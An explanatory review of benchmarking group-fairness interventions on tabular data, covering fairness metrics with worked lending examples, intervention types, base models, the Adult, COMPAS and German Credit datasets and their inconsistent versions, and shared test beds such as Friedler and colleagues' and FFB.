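# Benchmarking group-fairness interventions on tabular data: datasets, base models and comparability

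## Group fairness, interventions and base models

Group fairness requires some statistic of a classifier's decisions to be equal or nearly equal across groups of people. A classifier here is a program that makes a yes/no decision about a person, such as whether to give them a loan, promote them, or flag them as likely to be rearrested. A learning algorithm produces the classifier from tabular data, which is a table of past cases with one row for each person, one column for each recorded fact, and a column for the true outcome. The characteristic that divides people into groups for a fairness test, such as race or sex, is called the sensitive attribute.

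Classifiers built this way often accept members of one group at a much higher rate than members of another, or make more mistakes about one group. A fairness intervention changes a classifier's data, training or outputs to reduce such a gap. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) estimate in *BiMi Sheets*, a scheme for documenting these methods, that researchers have proposed hundreds of them in fifteen years. Researchers compare interventions by running benchmarks, in which they apply several to the same records and measure how accurate the resulting classifiers are and how large a gap remains.

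Deleting the sensitive attribute usually fails to remove group disparities, because other columns carry much of the same information. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained a decision tree to predict high incomes from US census records. The gap between men and women in the rate of high-income predictions was 16.5 percentage points with the sex column and 16.7 without it. On Dutch census data, deletion cut the gap from 34.9 points to 17.9, which is still large.

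### Measuring the gap

Suppose a lender's classifier has accepted or rejected 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B, and the lender knows who would repay. Those who would repay are the "truly positive" applicants, and their share of a group is that group's base rate. A true positive is an accepted applicant who would repay, and a false positive is an accepted applicant who would not.

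| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Truly positive | 40 | 25 |
| True positives | 24 | 12 |
| False positives | 6 | 6 |
| Selection rate (accepted ÷ all) | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| True positive rate (true positives ÷ truly positive) | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate (false positives ÷ truly negative) | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The classifier makes the correct decision for 78 people in group A (24 accepted, 54 refused) and 81 in group B (12 accepted, 69 refused), so its accuracy is 159/200, or 0.795.

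Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates. The demographic parity difference measures the shortfall:

demographic parity difference = |selection rate of A − selection rate of B| = 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12

The disparate impact ratio makes the same comparison by division:

disparate impact ratio = selection rate of B ÷ selection rate of A = 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.60

The ratio derives from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, which Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) quote in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, so a ratio of 0.60 fails. Studies define the ratio slightly differently. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, always divide by the privileged group's rate, so the ratio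 can exceed 1. Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, use the smaller of the two possible ratios, which never exceeds 1.

Equalized odds takes the true outcome into account. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed it as the condition that both the true positive rate and the false positive rate be equal across groups. The larger of the two gaps turns the condition into a single number:

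equalized odds difference = max(|0.60 − 0.48|, |0.10 − 0.08|) = 0.12

The parity difference and the equalized odds difference are equal in this example by coincidence, but they measure different things. A perfect classifier would accept exactly the 40 people in group A and the 25 in group B who would repay. Its equalized odds difference would be zero, but its parity difference would be 0.15, worse than the flawed classifier's 0.12. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity both because it can penalize a perfect classifier in this way and because a lender could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. The case for demographic parity is strongest where the recorded outcomes are suspect. If past managers hired unfairly, a classifier that reproduces their decisions perfectly also reproduces the unfairness, yet its equalized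 odds difference is zero.

### Three places to intervene

Pre-processing interventions change the training data. Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders describe, leaves every row intact but attaches a weight to it, so that some people count for more than others during training. A person in group s with recorded outcome y gets the weight

w(s, y) = P(S = s) × P(Y = y) ÷ P(S = s and Y = y)

The weight for each combination of group and outcome is how often it would occur if the two were unrelated, divided by how often it does occur. The 200 applicants can serve as training data. Half belong to group B, 32.5% of all applicants are truly positive, and 12.5% are both, so a positive member of group B gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.325 ÷ 0.125 = 1.3. The other weights are 0.9 for group B's negatives, 0.8125 for group A's positives and 1.125 for group A's negatives. Each group then has a weighted total of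 32.5 positives and 67.5 negatives, so group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted training data.

Classifiers trained on data repaired this way may still make unfair predictions. Agarwal and colleagues write that in practice they "still exhibit substantial unfairness". The weights above also target only demographic parity. Agrawal and colleagues derive a version for equal true positive rates, but they find no single set of weights for equalized odds, because its two conditions require different weights.

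In-processing interventions change the training procedure. A learning algorithm searches for the model with the lowest loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the training data. The simplest intervention adds a penalty:

training objective = prediction loss + η × gap

Suppose the choice is between the lender's classifier (error 0.205, parity difference 0.12) and an alternative with error 0.210 and parity difference 0.05, with the error rate used as the loss. With η = 0.05 the totals are 0.211 and 0.2125, so the original has the lower total. With η = 0.2 they are 0.229 and 0.220, so the fairer model does. Methods used in practice replace the raw gap with a smoother measure. Prejudice Remover, an older method, penalises the mutual information between the sensitive attribute and the predictions, which measures how much one reveals about the other. A related approach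 uses a constraint instead of a penalty and finds the most accurate model whose gap does not exceed a limit, called the relaxation level. Changing η or the relaxation level normally requires training the model again.

Post-processing interventions change a model's outputs without changing the model. Most classifiers compute a risk score for each person and accept everyone above a threshold. Group-specific thresholds use a different cut-off for each group. If the lender lowers group B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, perhaps 12 more people get loans, 5 of whom would repay. Group B's selection rate rises to 0.30, the parity difference falls to zero, and accuracy falls from 0.795 to 0.785.

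Equalized odds is harder to reach with one threshold per group, since the true and false positive rates must both match across groups and there may be no pair of thresholds at which they do. Hardt and colleagues therefore allow a group to have two thresholds, rejecting everyone below the lower one, accepting everyone above the upper one, and deciding by a weighted coin toss for anyone in between. Unprocessing reverses this adjustment. It re-optimises a fairness-constrained model's thresholds for accuracy alone, to recover its implicit unconstrained model, the one that would result with no fairness requirement.

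Setting a separate threshold for each group takes little computation, but the lender must know each applicant's group when making the decision. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this information may be missing. Kamiran and Calders exclude such methods from their own work, partly because an institution may be held legally accountable for decisions that openly use group membership.

### Base models and pairings

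Most interventions need an ordinary learning algorithm to act on. This is the base model, and three kinds matter most for tabular data.

Logistic regression multiplies each of a person's recorded facts by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. Each fact raises or lowers the total by an amount that does not depend on the others, unless the analyst manually adds columns that combine facts.

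A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions such as "is income above 30,000?". Each tree is trained on a random resample of the rows and uses only a random subset of the columns to choose the question at each branch, so the trees make different mistakes.

Gradient-boosted trees also combine many decision trees, but build them in sequence. Each new tree, usually small, corrects errors left by the earlier trees, and the final score is the sum of all the trees' outputs.

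Pairing an intervention with a base model means training that algorithm with the intervention attached, such as a random forest on reweighed data or boosted trees with group thresholds applied to their scores. Kamiran and Calders ran five ways of cleaning the data with five base classifiers, for 25 pairings. Not every pairing is possible. Reweighing requires an algorithm that accepts weights on its training rows. For algorithms that don't, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some rows and drop others until the group counts match what the weights would have produced. Threshold methods require scores, which all three base models supply.

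Penalties restrict the choice of base model the most. Logistic regression minimizes a smooth loss by gradient descent, so a smooth penalty is easy to add. A standard random forest has no such overall loss. It chooses each split by how well it separates the outcomes, so there is no obvious place to put the penalty. Boosted trees do use gradients, so they can take a penalty in principle, but someone has to implement it. Defrance and colleagues report that the version of Prejudice Remover in AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source toolkit, is available only for logistic regression.

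Agarwal and colleagues designed their "reductions" method to avoid this restriction. It is an in-processing method, but it works with almost any base model. In each round, it measures how far the current classifier violates the fairness constraint and raises the penalty for violating it further. It then uses that penalty to calculate a loss for accepting and a loss for refusing each person in the training data. These losses determine a new label and a weight for each row, so the base model can train on the rows as on any weighted dataset, without having the constraint built into it. The final classifier picks at random among the models from all the rounds.

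An intervention can run with a base model without being a good match for it. Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, includes a pre-processing step called Correlation Remover, which removes the other columns' linear correlation with the sensitive attribute. Any model can train on the result, but Defrance and colleagues expect it to suit linear models best. That makes sense, since a tree can still pick up nonlinear relationships.

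These restrictions make methods harder to compare. If a study tests Prejudice Remover on logistic regression and reweighing on boosted trees, and the second classifier performs better, the boosted trees may be the reason.

### The Pareto frontier and a limit on what any method can do

Interventions usually reduce the gap at some loss of accuracy, so a single score is rarely enough to compare them. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and the gap and strictly better on one of them. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates. The lender has three candidates: accuracy 0.795 with a parity difference of 0.12, accuracy 0.790 with 0.05, and accuracy 0.785 with zero. All three are on the frontier. A fourth with accuracy 0.780 and a difference of 0.08 is not, because the second is better on both.

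Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, formally define the frontier over every possible classifier for a given population. A benchmark can only plot trained models, so its frontier is the best found so far. Definitions also differ in how they treat the sign of the gap. Sakata and Fukuchi take the absolute value, so favouring group B by 0.05 is as bad as favouring group A by 0.05. Kamiran and Calders keep the sign and count a reversed gap as lower than no gap, so their frontier includes some models that the other definition would exclude.

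Some fairness goals conflict whatever method is used. A score is calibrated within groups if, for example, about 70% of the people who score 0.7 in each group turn out positive. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a calibrated score can also give the truly positive the same average score in each group, and likewise the truly negative, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting all three conditions approximately requires data close to one of those two cases.

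Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a version for yes/no decisions that a reader can check by hand. Let p be a group's base rate, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of accepted people who are truly positive. Then in every group

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × true positive rate

For group A, where PPV is 24/30 = 0.8, this gives 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.10, as in the table. If both groups must have a PPV of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.60, group A's false positive rate stays at 0.10, but group B's has to be 0.05, only because its base rate is lower. No intervention can equalise PPV, true positive rate and false positive rate while the base rates differ and the classifier makes mistakes. A method that does well on one fairness metric may therefore have to do badly on another.

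### The four choices in every benchmark

Benchmarking fairness interventions requires choosing a dataset, a base model, a split and a metric. Friedler and colleagues built their test bed to keep these choices separate, because earlier authors had often combined the code for preparing a dataset with the code for a particular method, which made fair comparison difficult.

A scenario is a dataset paired with one of its sensitive attributes. The scenario fixes the base rates, and therefore how sharply the fairness metrics conflict. The base model determines which interventions can run and how accurate the model is before any intervention.

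The split is one random division of the dataset into training and test sets. It matters because the groups in the test set can be small. Only 25 people in the lender's group B are truly positive, so changing the decision for one of them moves that group's true positive rate by 0.04, a third of the equalized odds difference.

Whether an intervention succeeds depends on the fairness metric. Lowering group B's threshold reduced the parity difference to zero, but the equalized odds difference only fell from 0.12 to 0.08, and group B now has the higher true positive rate.

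## The datasets that fairness studies use

Most studies that test fairness interventions use at least one of three datasets. Adult contains records from a US census survey, COMPAS describes criminal defendants in one Florida county, and German Credit lists loans that a German bank made in the 1970s. A handful of other datasets are used less often, and many more appear in only one or two papers.

### How often researchers use each dataset

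*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest count. Its authors searched seven large conferences and more than twenty specialist workshops, from 2014 to June 2021, for articles whose titles contained a string such as "fair", "bias", "equal" or "parit". After manually removing articles that used the words in another sense, they found 226 datasets in the 558 remaining articles. More than 100 of the datasets appeared in only one article, and only nine appeared in ten or more. Adult was the most common, appearing in 118 articles, followed by COMPAS with 81 and German Credit with 35. These counts are small relative to 558 partly because many of the articles study images, text or search rankings, where tabular data on borrowers or defendants is of little use.

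For *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) searched Google Scholar for "fairness datasets" along with words such as "bias" and "public". They kept tabular datasets that anyone could download and that at least three fairness papers had used. For each dataset, they list the papers that used it, including only those they judged important by citations and venue. They give no totals, but their lists contain 50 different papers for Adult, 26 for COMPAS and 19 for German Credit.

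*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort et al., 2022) covers only papers about fairness interventions, so its figures are the most relevant to benchmarking. Of the 324 papers that ran experiments, 77% used the Adult dataset. The average paper used 2.7 datasets, and the most common number was two.

The newest count comes from Nepomuceno and Petrillo's *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025). They searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, for computer-science papers with both "software" and "fairness" in the title, abstract or keywords. The search, updated in September 2025, returned 1,722 papers. Screening and a check of citations left 95.

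| Dataset | Fabris and colleagues (558 articles, all data types) | Le Quy and colleagues (selected papers) | Hort and colleagues (324 papers on interventions) | Nepomuceno and Petrillo (95 software studies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 (21%) | 50 | 249 (77%) | 48 (51%) |
| COMPAS | 81 (15%) | 26 | 166 (51%) | 30 (32%) |
| German Credit | 35 (6%) | 19 | 97 (30%) | 37 (39%) |
| Communities and Crime | 26 (5%) | 16 | 42 (13%) | not listed |
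| Bank Marketing | 19 (3%) | 15 | 38 (12%) | 27 (28%) |
| Law School | 17 (3%) | 9 | 33 (10%) | not listed |
| Credit Card Default | 11 (2%) | 7 | 24 (7%) | 18 (19%) |
| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) | under 10 | not covered | 14 (4%) | 17 (18%) |
| Ricci | under 10 | 6 | 4 (1%) | not listed |

### Whether the concentration has eased

Reliance on Adult has eased a little, though less than the table seems to show. Adult's share falls from 77% in Hort and colleagues' survey to 51% in Nepomuceno and Petrillo's 2025 mapping, but the two percentages have different bases. The mapping includes studies of how to plan software or set its requirements, and some of those may use no dataset at all.

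Comparing each dataset with Adult avoids this problem. For every ten papers that used Adult, Hort and colleagues counted 1.5 that used Bank Marketing and 0.6 that used MEPS. In the 2025 mapping, the figures are 5.6 and 3.5. German Credit rises from 3.9 to 7.7 and overtakes COMPAS. Software engineering researchers seem to test on a wider range of datasets, but the same three are still the most used. These figures don't show a trend over time, because the mapping pools papers from about 2017 to 2025 and covers one research community, which may always have chosen its datasets differently.

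*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) provides better evidence of change. Its main study covers papers up to 2021, and a follow-up checked the findings against papers from 2023. Practices were largely the same, except that researchers had quickly taken up Folktables, a set of prediction tasks built from newer US census data and meant to replace Adult. Hort and colleagues had found only three papers that used this newer census data.

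Five papers from 2026, too few to count as a survey, suggest that researchers mostly use the new datasets alongside the old ones. All five use COMPAS. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* runs its main tests on the newer census data, then adds Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. *Where to Intervene?*, a benchmark on artificially generated data, uses a newer census task alongside Adult and COMPAS. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* replaces Adult with Folktables but keeps COMPAS. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* uses only Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* uses 36 datasets, all from FairGround, a corpus of 44. Simson, Fabris and colleagues assembled FairGround in *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) to widen the choice of datasets.

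### What the main datasets contain

The table lists the best-known version of each dataset. Most of the details come from Le Quy et al. and Fabris et al.

| Dataset | Source and period | Rows | What the classifier predicts | Usual sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | US Current Population Survey, March 1994 | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 a year | Sex, race, sometimes age |
| COMPAS | Court, jail and risk-score records from Broward County, Florida, 2013–14 | 7,214 | Rearrest within two years | Race, sometimes sex |
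| German Credit | Loans by a bank in southern Germany, 1973–75 | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | Age, sex |
| Bank Marketing | Phone campaigns by a Portuguese bank, 2008–13 | 45,211 | Whether the customer takes out a term deposit | Age, marital status |
| MEPS | US survey of medical care, insurance and spending, 2015 and 2016 | about 16,000 to 18,000 in each panel | High or low use of medical care | Race |
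| Law School | Survey of students at 163 US law schools, 1991 | 20,798 | Passing the bar exam | Race, sex |
| Ricci | Promotion exam at a US fire department, 2003 | 118 | Whether the candidate's score qualifies for promotion | Race |

Adult and German Credit began as general tests for learning algorithms. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted Adult from the census survey and donated it in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a free online archive that already held German Credit. Researchers studying discrimination adopted the datasets more than a decade later. Pedreschi and colleagues used German Credit in 2008, and Calders and colleagues used both in 2009. Fabris and colleagues think these early papers probably explain the datasets' later status as fairness benchmarks. Many papers treat sex as a sensitive attribute in German Credit, although no one can reliably recover it from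 the records.

The COMPAS dataset takes its name from a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the tool's scores for defendants in Broward County, matched them with court and jail records, and reported that the tool was biased against black defendants. They also published the data. Fairness researchers now mostly use it to train new classifiers that predict rearrest from a defendant's age, criminal record and current charge.

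Bank Marketing came from a study of telephone sales, and the earliest fairness papers that Le Quy and colleagues list for it date from 2016. It contains neither race nor sex, so researchers use age and marital status instead. Law School comes from a Law School Admission Council study of who passes the bar exam. Four papers brought it into fairness research in 2017, and some studies use it to predict first-year grades instead of the exam result. Fairness studies probably use MEPS largely because the AI Fairness 360 toolkit (AIF360) comes with the survey data already prepared.

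The Ricci dataset records the promotion exam at the centre of *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a discrimination case that the US Supreme Court decided in 2009. The city discarded the exam results and promoted nobody based on them, which led to the lawsuit. The dataset's promotion column therefore marks the candidates whose combined written and oral score was at least 70, rather than real promotions. Of the 68 white candidates, 41 reached that score, as did 15 of the 50 others. Since the combined score is also a column, a classifier can predict the promotion column perfectly, and Le Quy and colleagues' logistic regression did.

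The Ricci dataset has only 118 rows, so a fairness measurement on a test split can differ greatly from its value on the whole dataset. A perfect classifier would reproduce the promotion column, in which 60% of white candidates and 30% of the others were promoted, so its demographic parity difference over the whole dataset would be 0.30. Le Quy and colleagues measured 0.17 because they tested on only 30% of the rows, about 35 people.

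### One name, several datasets

A paper that reports results "on Adult" or "on COMPAS" may be using any of several tables.

| Name | Rows | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Both files in the UCI archive |
| Adult | 47,621 | The version in *Where to Intervene?*, with ten columns for prediction |
| Adult | 45,222 | Both files, without rows that have missing values |
| Adult | 32,561 | The archive's training file alone, which Friedler and colleagues split again for their benchmark |
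| Adult | 30,162 | The same file after they removed rows with missing values |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | ProPublica's two-year file |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | The same file after ProPublica's filters |
| COMPAS | 6,167 | Friedler and colleagues' version, also after ProPublica's filters |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | The 6,172 rows with only black and white defendants |
| COMPAS | 5,050 | The version in *Where to Intervene?* |

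Most of the differences between versions of Adult come from two decisions. The archive divides the data into a training file and a test file, and some studies use only the training file. Others delete the 3,620 people with a missing value, usually for occupation or type of employer. For COMPAS, the main filter drops defendants whose arrest and risk screening were more than 30 days apart, since the score may relate to a different arrest. ProPublica also published a separate file for violent rearrest, which has 4,743 rows before filtering and 4,020 or 4,010 after, depending on the study.

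Studies of the same dataset can differ in the groups they compare as well as the rows they keep. COMPAS records six racial categories, and Simson, Fabris and Kern found eight ways of handling them among 59 papers that gave enough detail. One paper kept all six. Another 38 deleted some of the smaller groups, most often leaving only black and white defendants, and 20 merged groups, for instance into "African-American" and "Other". As a result, some papers report the race gap on COMPAS as the gap between black and white defendants, and others as the gap between black defendants and everyone else. German Credit has a smaller version of this problem with age. Friedler and colleagues count a 25-year-old borrower as an adult, while Le Quy and colleagues count the same person as young.

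Simson, Fabris and Kern looked most closely at Bank Marketing. The UCI archive holds four files under that name, ranging from 4,119 to 45,211 rows. Across nine papers, they found seven different combinations of file, sensitive attribute and coding. Even the papers that used age grouped it differently. Some compared customers aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older, whereas *FairRF* (2026), a paper on a method for tuning models, divides customers at 25.

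To test whether this matters, they trained thirteen ordinary models, without any fairness intervention, on each of the seven versions. They ranked the models by F1 score, which is high when a model finds most of the true positives with few false alarms, and by equalized odds difference. The average correlation between versions was 0.75 for the F1 rankings but only 0.04 for the equalized odds rankings, so the fairest model on one version of Bank Marketing was almost no help in predicting the fairest on another. They repeated the comparison with the fairness interventions from Friedler and colleagues' benchmark, and those rankings were also unstable.

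Readers often cannot tell which version of a dataset a paper used. Simson, Fabris and Kern examined 262 uses of datasets for prediction. In half of them, a reader would have to guess which columns the classifier received, or could not work it out at all. Published code would show the columns, but they found code for only 39% of the dataset uses in their sample.

### Why the same few datasets persist

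Researchers use these datasets partly because anyone can download them without asking permission and they include sensitive attributes, which many datasets lack. Privacy law and caution discourage organisations from recording race, religion or disability. None of the 36 tabular datasets that Simson, Fabris and Kern studied recorded religion or belief, and only three recorded disability or health conditions. Researchers test fairness by sex, race and age largely because data on those attributes is available.

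A useful test dataset also needs outcomes that differ between groups. If the outcomes were similar, an unconstrained model might show little disparity for an intervention to reduce. In Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000. In COMPAS, police rearrested 52% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants within two years. In Law School, 92% of white students and 72% of other students passed the bar exam. Fabris and colleagues regard these differences, together with the sensitive attributes and an origin in real human processes, as the datasets' fundamental merit.

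Toolkits make the familiar datasets easier to use. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, AIF360 comes with five: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and MEPS. Chen and colleagues used those five in 2023 to compare seventeen interventions. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) also loads its data through AIF360, explaining that the toolkit's datasets "do not require additional pre-processing or cleaning". Using the toolkit's loader saves work, and two papers that do so at least start from the same table, but they also adopt the toolkit's decisions. For example, AIF360's interventions are built for a sensitive attribute with two values, which gives researchers a practical reason to reduce six racial categories to two.

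The strongest reason for using Adult and COMPAS may be comparison with earlier work. An author who proposes a new intervention has to show that it beats existing ones, and most published results for those are on these two datasets. Reviewers also know what to expect from them. Fabris and colleagues add that using them signals that the author knows the field's customs and has not made up data to suit the method. Each new paper on Adult gives the next author another result to match. Hort and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have criticised both datasets as benchmarks. They still advise authors who want a simple comparison with existing work to include at least Adult and COMPAS, and to test on three or more datasets if they can.

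## The view that a shared test bed can rank methods

Papers on fairness interventions often report conflicting results because each team prepares the data, splits it and scores the methods in its own way. Many researchers therefore want a shared test bed, a program that runs every method on the same prepared data with the same splits and metrics. Any remaining difference in results should then come from the methods themselves and show which ones work.

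Inconsistencies in published results are a good reason to want a shared test bed. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) collected the accuracies reported in five earlier papers. They differed by up to 0.17 on Adult and 0.09 on German Credit. One paper reported about 0.68 on Adult, although a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is right 76% of the time. The five papers tested different methods, so some of the spread may reflect real differences between them. But the papers also used different data preparation and splits, and a reader can't separate the two causes.

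A recent dispute over large language models (LLMs) shows how a common set-up can help rank methods. Several papers had reported that LLMs predict tabular outcomes fairly and accurately if the prompt includes a few well-chosen examples. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* tested eight such methods and eight conventional interventions on the same six scenarios. The conventional methods were fairer, and their accuracy was 11% higher on average. The earlier papers had mostly used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and outcome, which real populations don't have. Balancing the test set improved the LLM methods' fairness by at least 36%. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, but the stronger LLMs tested did not beat the conventional methods either.

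Shared tests also have a good record elsewhere in machine learning. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the US defence research agency DARPA adopted the "common task framework" in the late 1980s to replace grand claims about artificial intelligence with concrete problems. Teams train models on an agreed dataset, an impartial third party scores them on secret test data, and the results appear on a public leaderboard. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) recounts the statistician David Donoho's argument that this arrangement is a primary reason for machine learning's success.

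Fairness test beds have only part of this arrangement. They share data and metrics, but anyone can download the test data. They also need at least two metrics, one for accuracy and one for fairness. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends the framework but warns that communities using it have tended to pursue a single accuracy metric and neglect everything else.

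### Friedler and colleagues' test bed

Friedler and colleagues built one of the earliest test beds for fairness interventions and released it with a preprint in February 2018. They thought organisations had been slow to adopt these interventions mainly because nobody could compare them properly, and they hoped consistent tests would show which were "best-in-class".

Their program keeps data preparation, training and scoring as separate stages and saves the files from each, so a researcher can add a dataset, method or metric without changing the rest. The five datasets are Adult, German Credit, Ricci and ProPublica's two COMPAS files. The program cleans each dataset once, then makes versions for methods with different needs. Some methods accept only numbers, so a category such as occupation becomes a set of yes/no columns. Others accept only two groups, so one version merges everyone outside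 the privileged group into a single group.

Friedler and colleagues tested four fairness methods. Disparate Impact Remover, a pre-processing method, shifts the values in each column until their distribution is the same in every group, and leaves the recorded outcomes alone. The other three are in-processing methods:

- Two Naive Bayes trains a separate model for each group and adjusts the models until the gap in selection rates shrinks.
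- Prejudice Remover adds a fairness penalty to logistic regression.
- A method by Zafar and colleagues limits the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the model's decisions, which measures how closely the two move together.

For comparison, they also ran four ordinary classifiers: logistic regression, a decision tree, naive Bayes and a support vector machine (SVM). Every method ran on ten random splits, each with two-thirds of the rows for training and one-third for testing. Each fairness method has a setting that controls how much accuracy it gives up, and the program tried a range of values for that setting.

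Friedler and colleagues found that no method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on all five datasets. Fairness also varied greatly across splits, even for a single method, which they believed nobody had reported before. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, Zafar and colleagues' method seemed to offer the best balance, but its disparate impact ratio varied so much across splits that Friedler and colleagues thought it might be a less desirable choice. Some variation across splits is unavoidable on a dataset as small as Ricci. Agrawal and colleagues later studied the effect of splits as well.

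The fairness measures showed a clearer pattern than the methods, with most falling into two clusters whose members rose and fell together. One cluster contains measures of selection rates, such as the disparate impact ratio and the demographic parity difference, and the other contains measures of the classifier's accuracy for each group, such as the true positive rate. The second cluster also followed overall accuracy, so Friedler and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy mainly concerns selection rates. That makes sense, since even a perfect classifier can select groups at different rates. The evidence for two clusters is fairly thin, though. Friedler and colleagues illustrate them with two pairings of a dataset and a method, and Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, thought that all four of their metrics, two from each cluster, moved together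 on Adult.

Friedler and colleagues also paired Disparate Impact Remover with several ordinary classifiers. The choice of classifier changed accuracy but hardly changed fairness. The SVMs were more accurate when the data had only two groups, perhaps because the method adjusts each group separately and does less damage when the groups are large. This result helps the case for ranking, because if a pre-processing method has much the same effect on fairness whatever model follows it, a test on one base model is some evidence about the others. However, they showed this for only one method.

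They ended with three recommendations:

- Authors should report results for more than one reasonable way of preparing the data, and should compare methods only on the same preparation.
- Nobody should introduce a new fairness measure unless it behaves differently from the existing ones. Error rates by group, plus either the disparate impact ratio or the difference in selection rates, make a good minimum set.
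- Authors should report results over a moderate number of random splits, because a single split is not enough.

When Friedler and colleagues published the final paper in 2019, they added sensitivity to data preparation to the findings in the abstract.

### Faults in a shared pipeline

Mistakes in a shared pipeline affect every method in the comparison. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) describes several in Friedler and colleagues' code. The code chose each method's settings by their performance on the test data, so the test data no longer gave an independent check. It tuned the fairness methods but left the ordinary classifiers at their default settings. It did not put numeric columns on a common scale, and it dropped rows with missing values. It also did not fix the random seeds, so nobody could recreate the same splits.

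Schelter and colleagues tested on German Credit whether tuning the base model matters. They trained logistic regression and decision trees with and without tuning, combined them with several pre-processing and post-processing methods, and repeated everything with 16 random seeds, for 1,344 runs. In many cases, tuning raised accuracy and made fairness vary less between splits. They concluded that the instability in Friedler and colleagues' results might largely come from untuned models. This is plausible, but the experiment covers one dataset of 1,000 people, and tuning did not help in every case.

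Their test on Ricci shows the problem more clearly. When the columns were not rescaled, logistic regression often scored below 50%, worse than guessing, while decision trees were unaffected. A benchmark that skipped rescaling would show trees far ahead of logistic regression, even though every method ran on the same data and splits.

In the Adult dataset, native country is missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people, so dropping incomplete rows changes who is in the data. But when Schelter and colleagues kept those rows and filled in the missing values, the disparate impact ratio did not change significantly.

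### In-processing methods on neural networks

Han and colleagues built the Fair Fairness Benchmark for in-processing methods on neural networks, which Friedler and colleagues had not tested. It covers ten tabular datasets and four face-image datasets, with 45,079 training runs that took 14,428 GPU-hours. For every tabular dataset, they use a network with two layers of 256 units, and they rescale numeric columns and encode categories in the same way.

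Before comparing methods, Han and colleagues trained unconstrained networks ten times on each dataset to see whether there was a gap to reduce. They advise against using German Credit, Bank Marketing, a larger census dataset called KDD Census, and three of the five newer census tasks. On the newer task of predicting whether a person has moved house, the demographic parity difference was below 0.2 percentage points. On German Credit, the gap between men and women averaged 7.4 points, but its standard deviation across runs was 4.4 points, so an intervention could appear to close it by luck.

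The table shows the seven methods they compared.

| Method | What it adds to training | What Han and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDP, DiffEopp, DiffEodd | A smooth penalty on the gap in selection rates, in true positive rates, or in both true and false positive rates | A larger penalty usually gives more fairness |
| Prejudice Remover | A penalty on the mutual information between predictions and the sensitive attribute | The same |
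| HSIC | A penalty on any statistical dependence between predictions and the sensitive attribute, including nonlinear dependence | Best trade-off overall, especially on tabular data, but weaker on images |
| Adversarial debiasing | A second network that tries to guess the sensitive attribute from the predictions, while the main network learns to prevent it | Unstable, with no consistent trade-off and little response to its settings |
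| LAFTR | A new representation of the data that keeps useful information but hides the sensitive attribute from a second network | Steadiest fairness during training |

HSIC had not been a popular baseline, so a researcher who compared a new method only with the usual ones would have missed the strongest competitor. Supporters of shared test beds hope for results like this. But Han and colleagues divided each method's scores by those of the unconstrained network and combined many datasets in one plot, so the best method overall need not be the best on each dataset. They also tested no pre-processing or post-processing methods, and their tabular results all come from one small network. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about whether HSIC would beat group thresholds on boosted trees.

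Han and colleagues' results on training are probably more general. For most methods, fairness fluctuated more than accuracy during training, so the result can depend on when a researcher stops. They stopped training once the learning rate (the size of each training step) had fallen to a set level, and found that fairness had usually settled by then.

### Pre-processing methods

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) presents FairPrep, a test bed for pre-processing methods that is different from Schelter and colleagues' tool of the same name. The test bed standardises the datasets, the sequence of steps, the training, validation and test splits, and the metrics. A researcher lists the datasets, methods and models in a file, and the program runs every valid combination.

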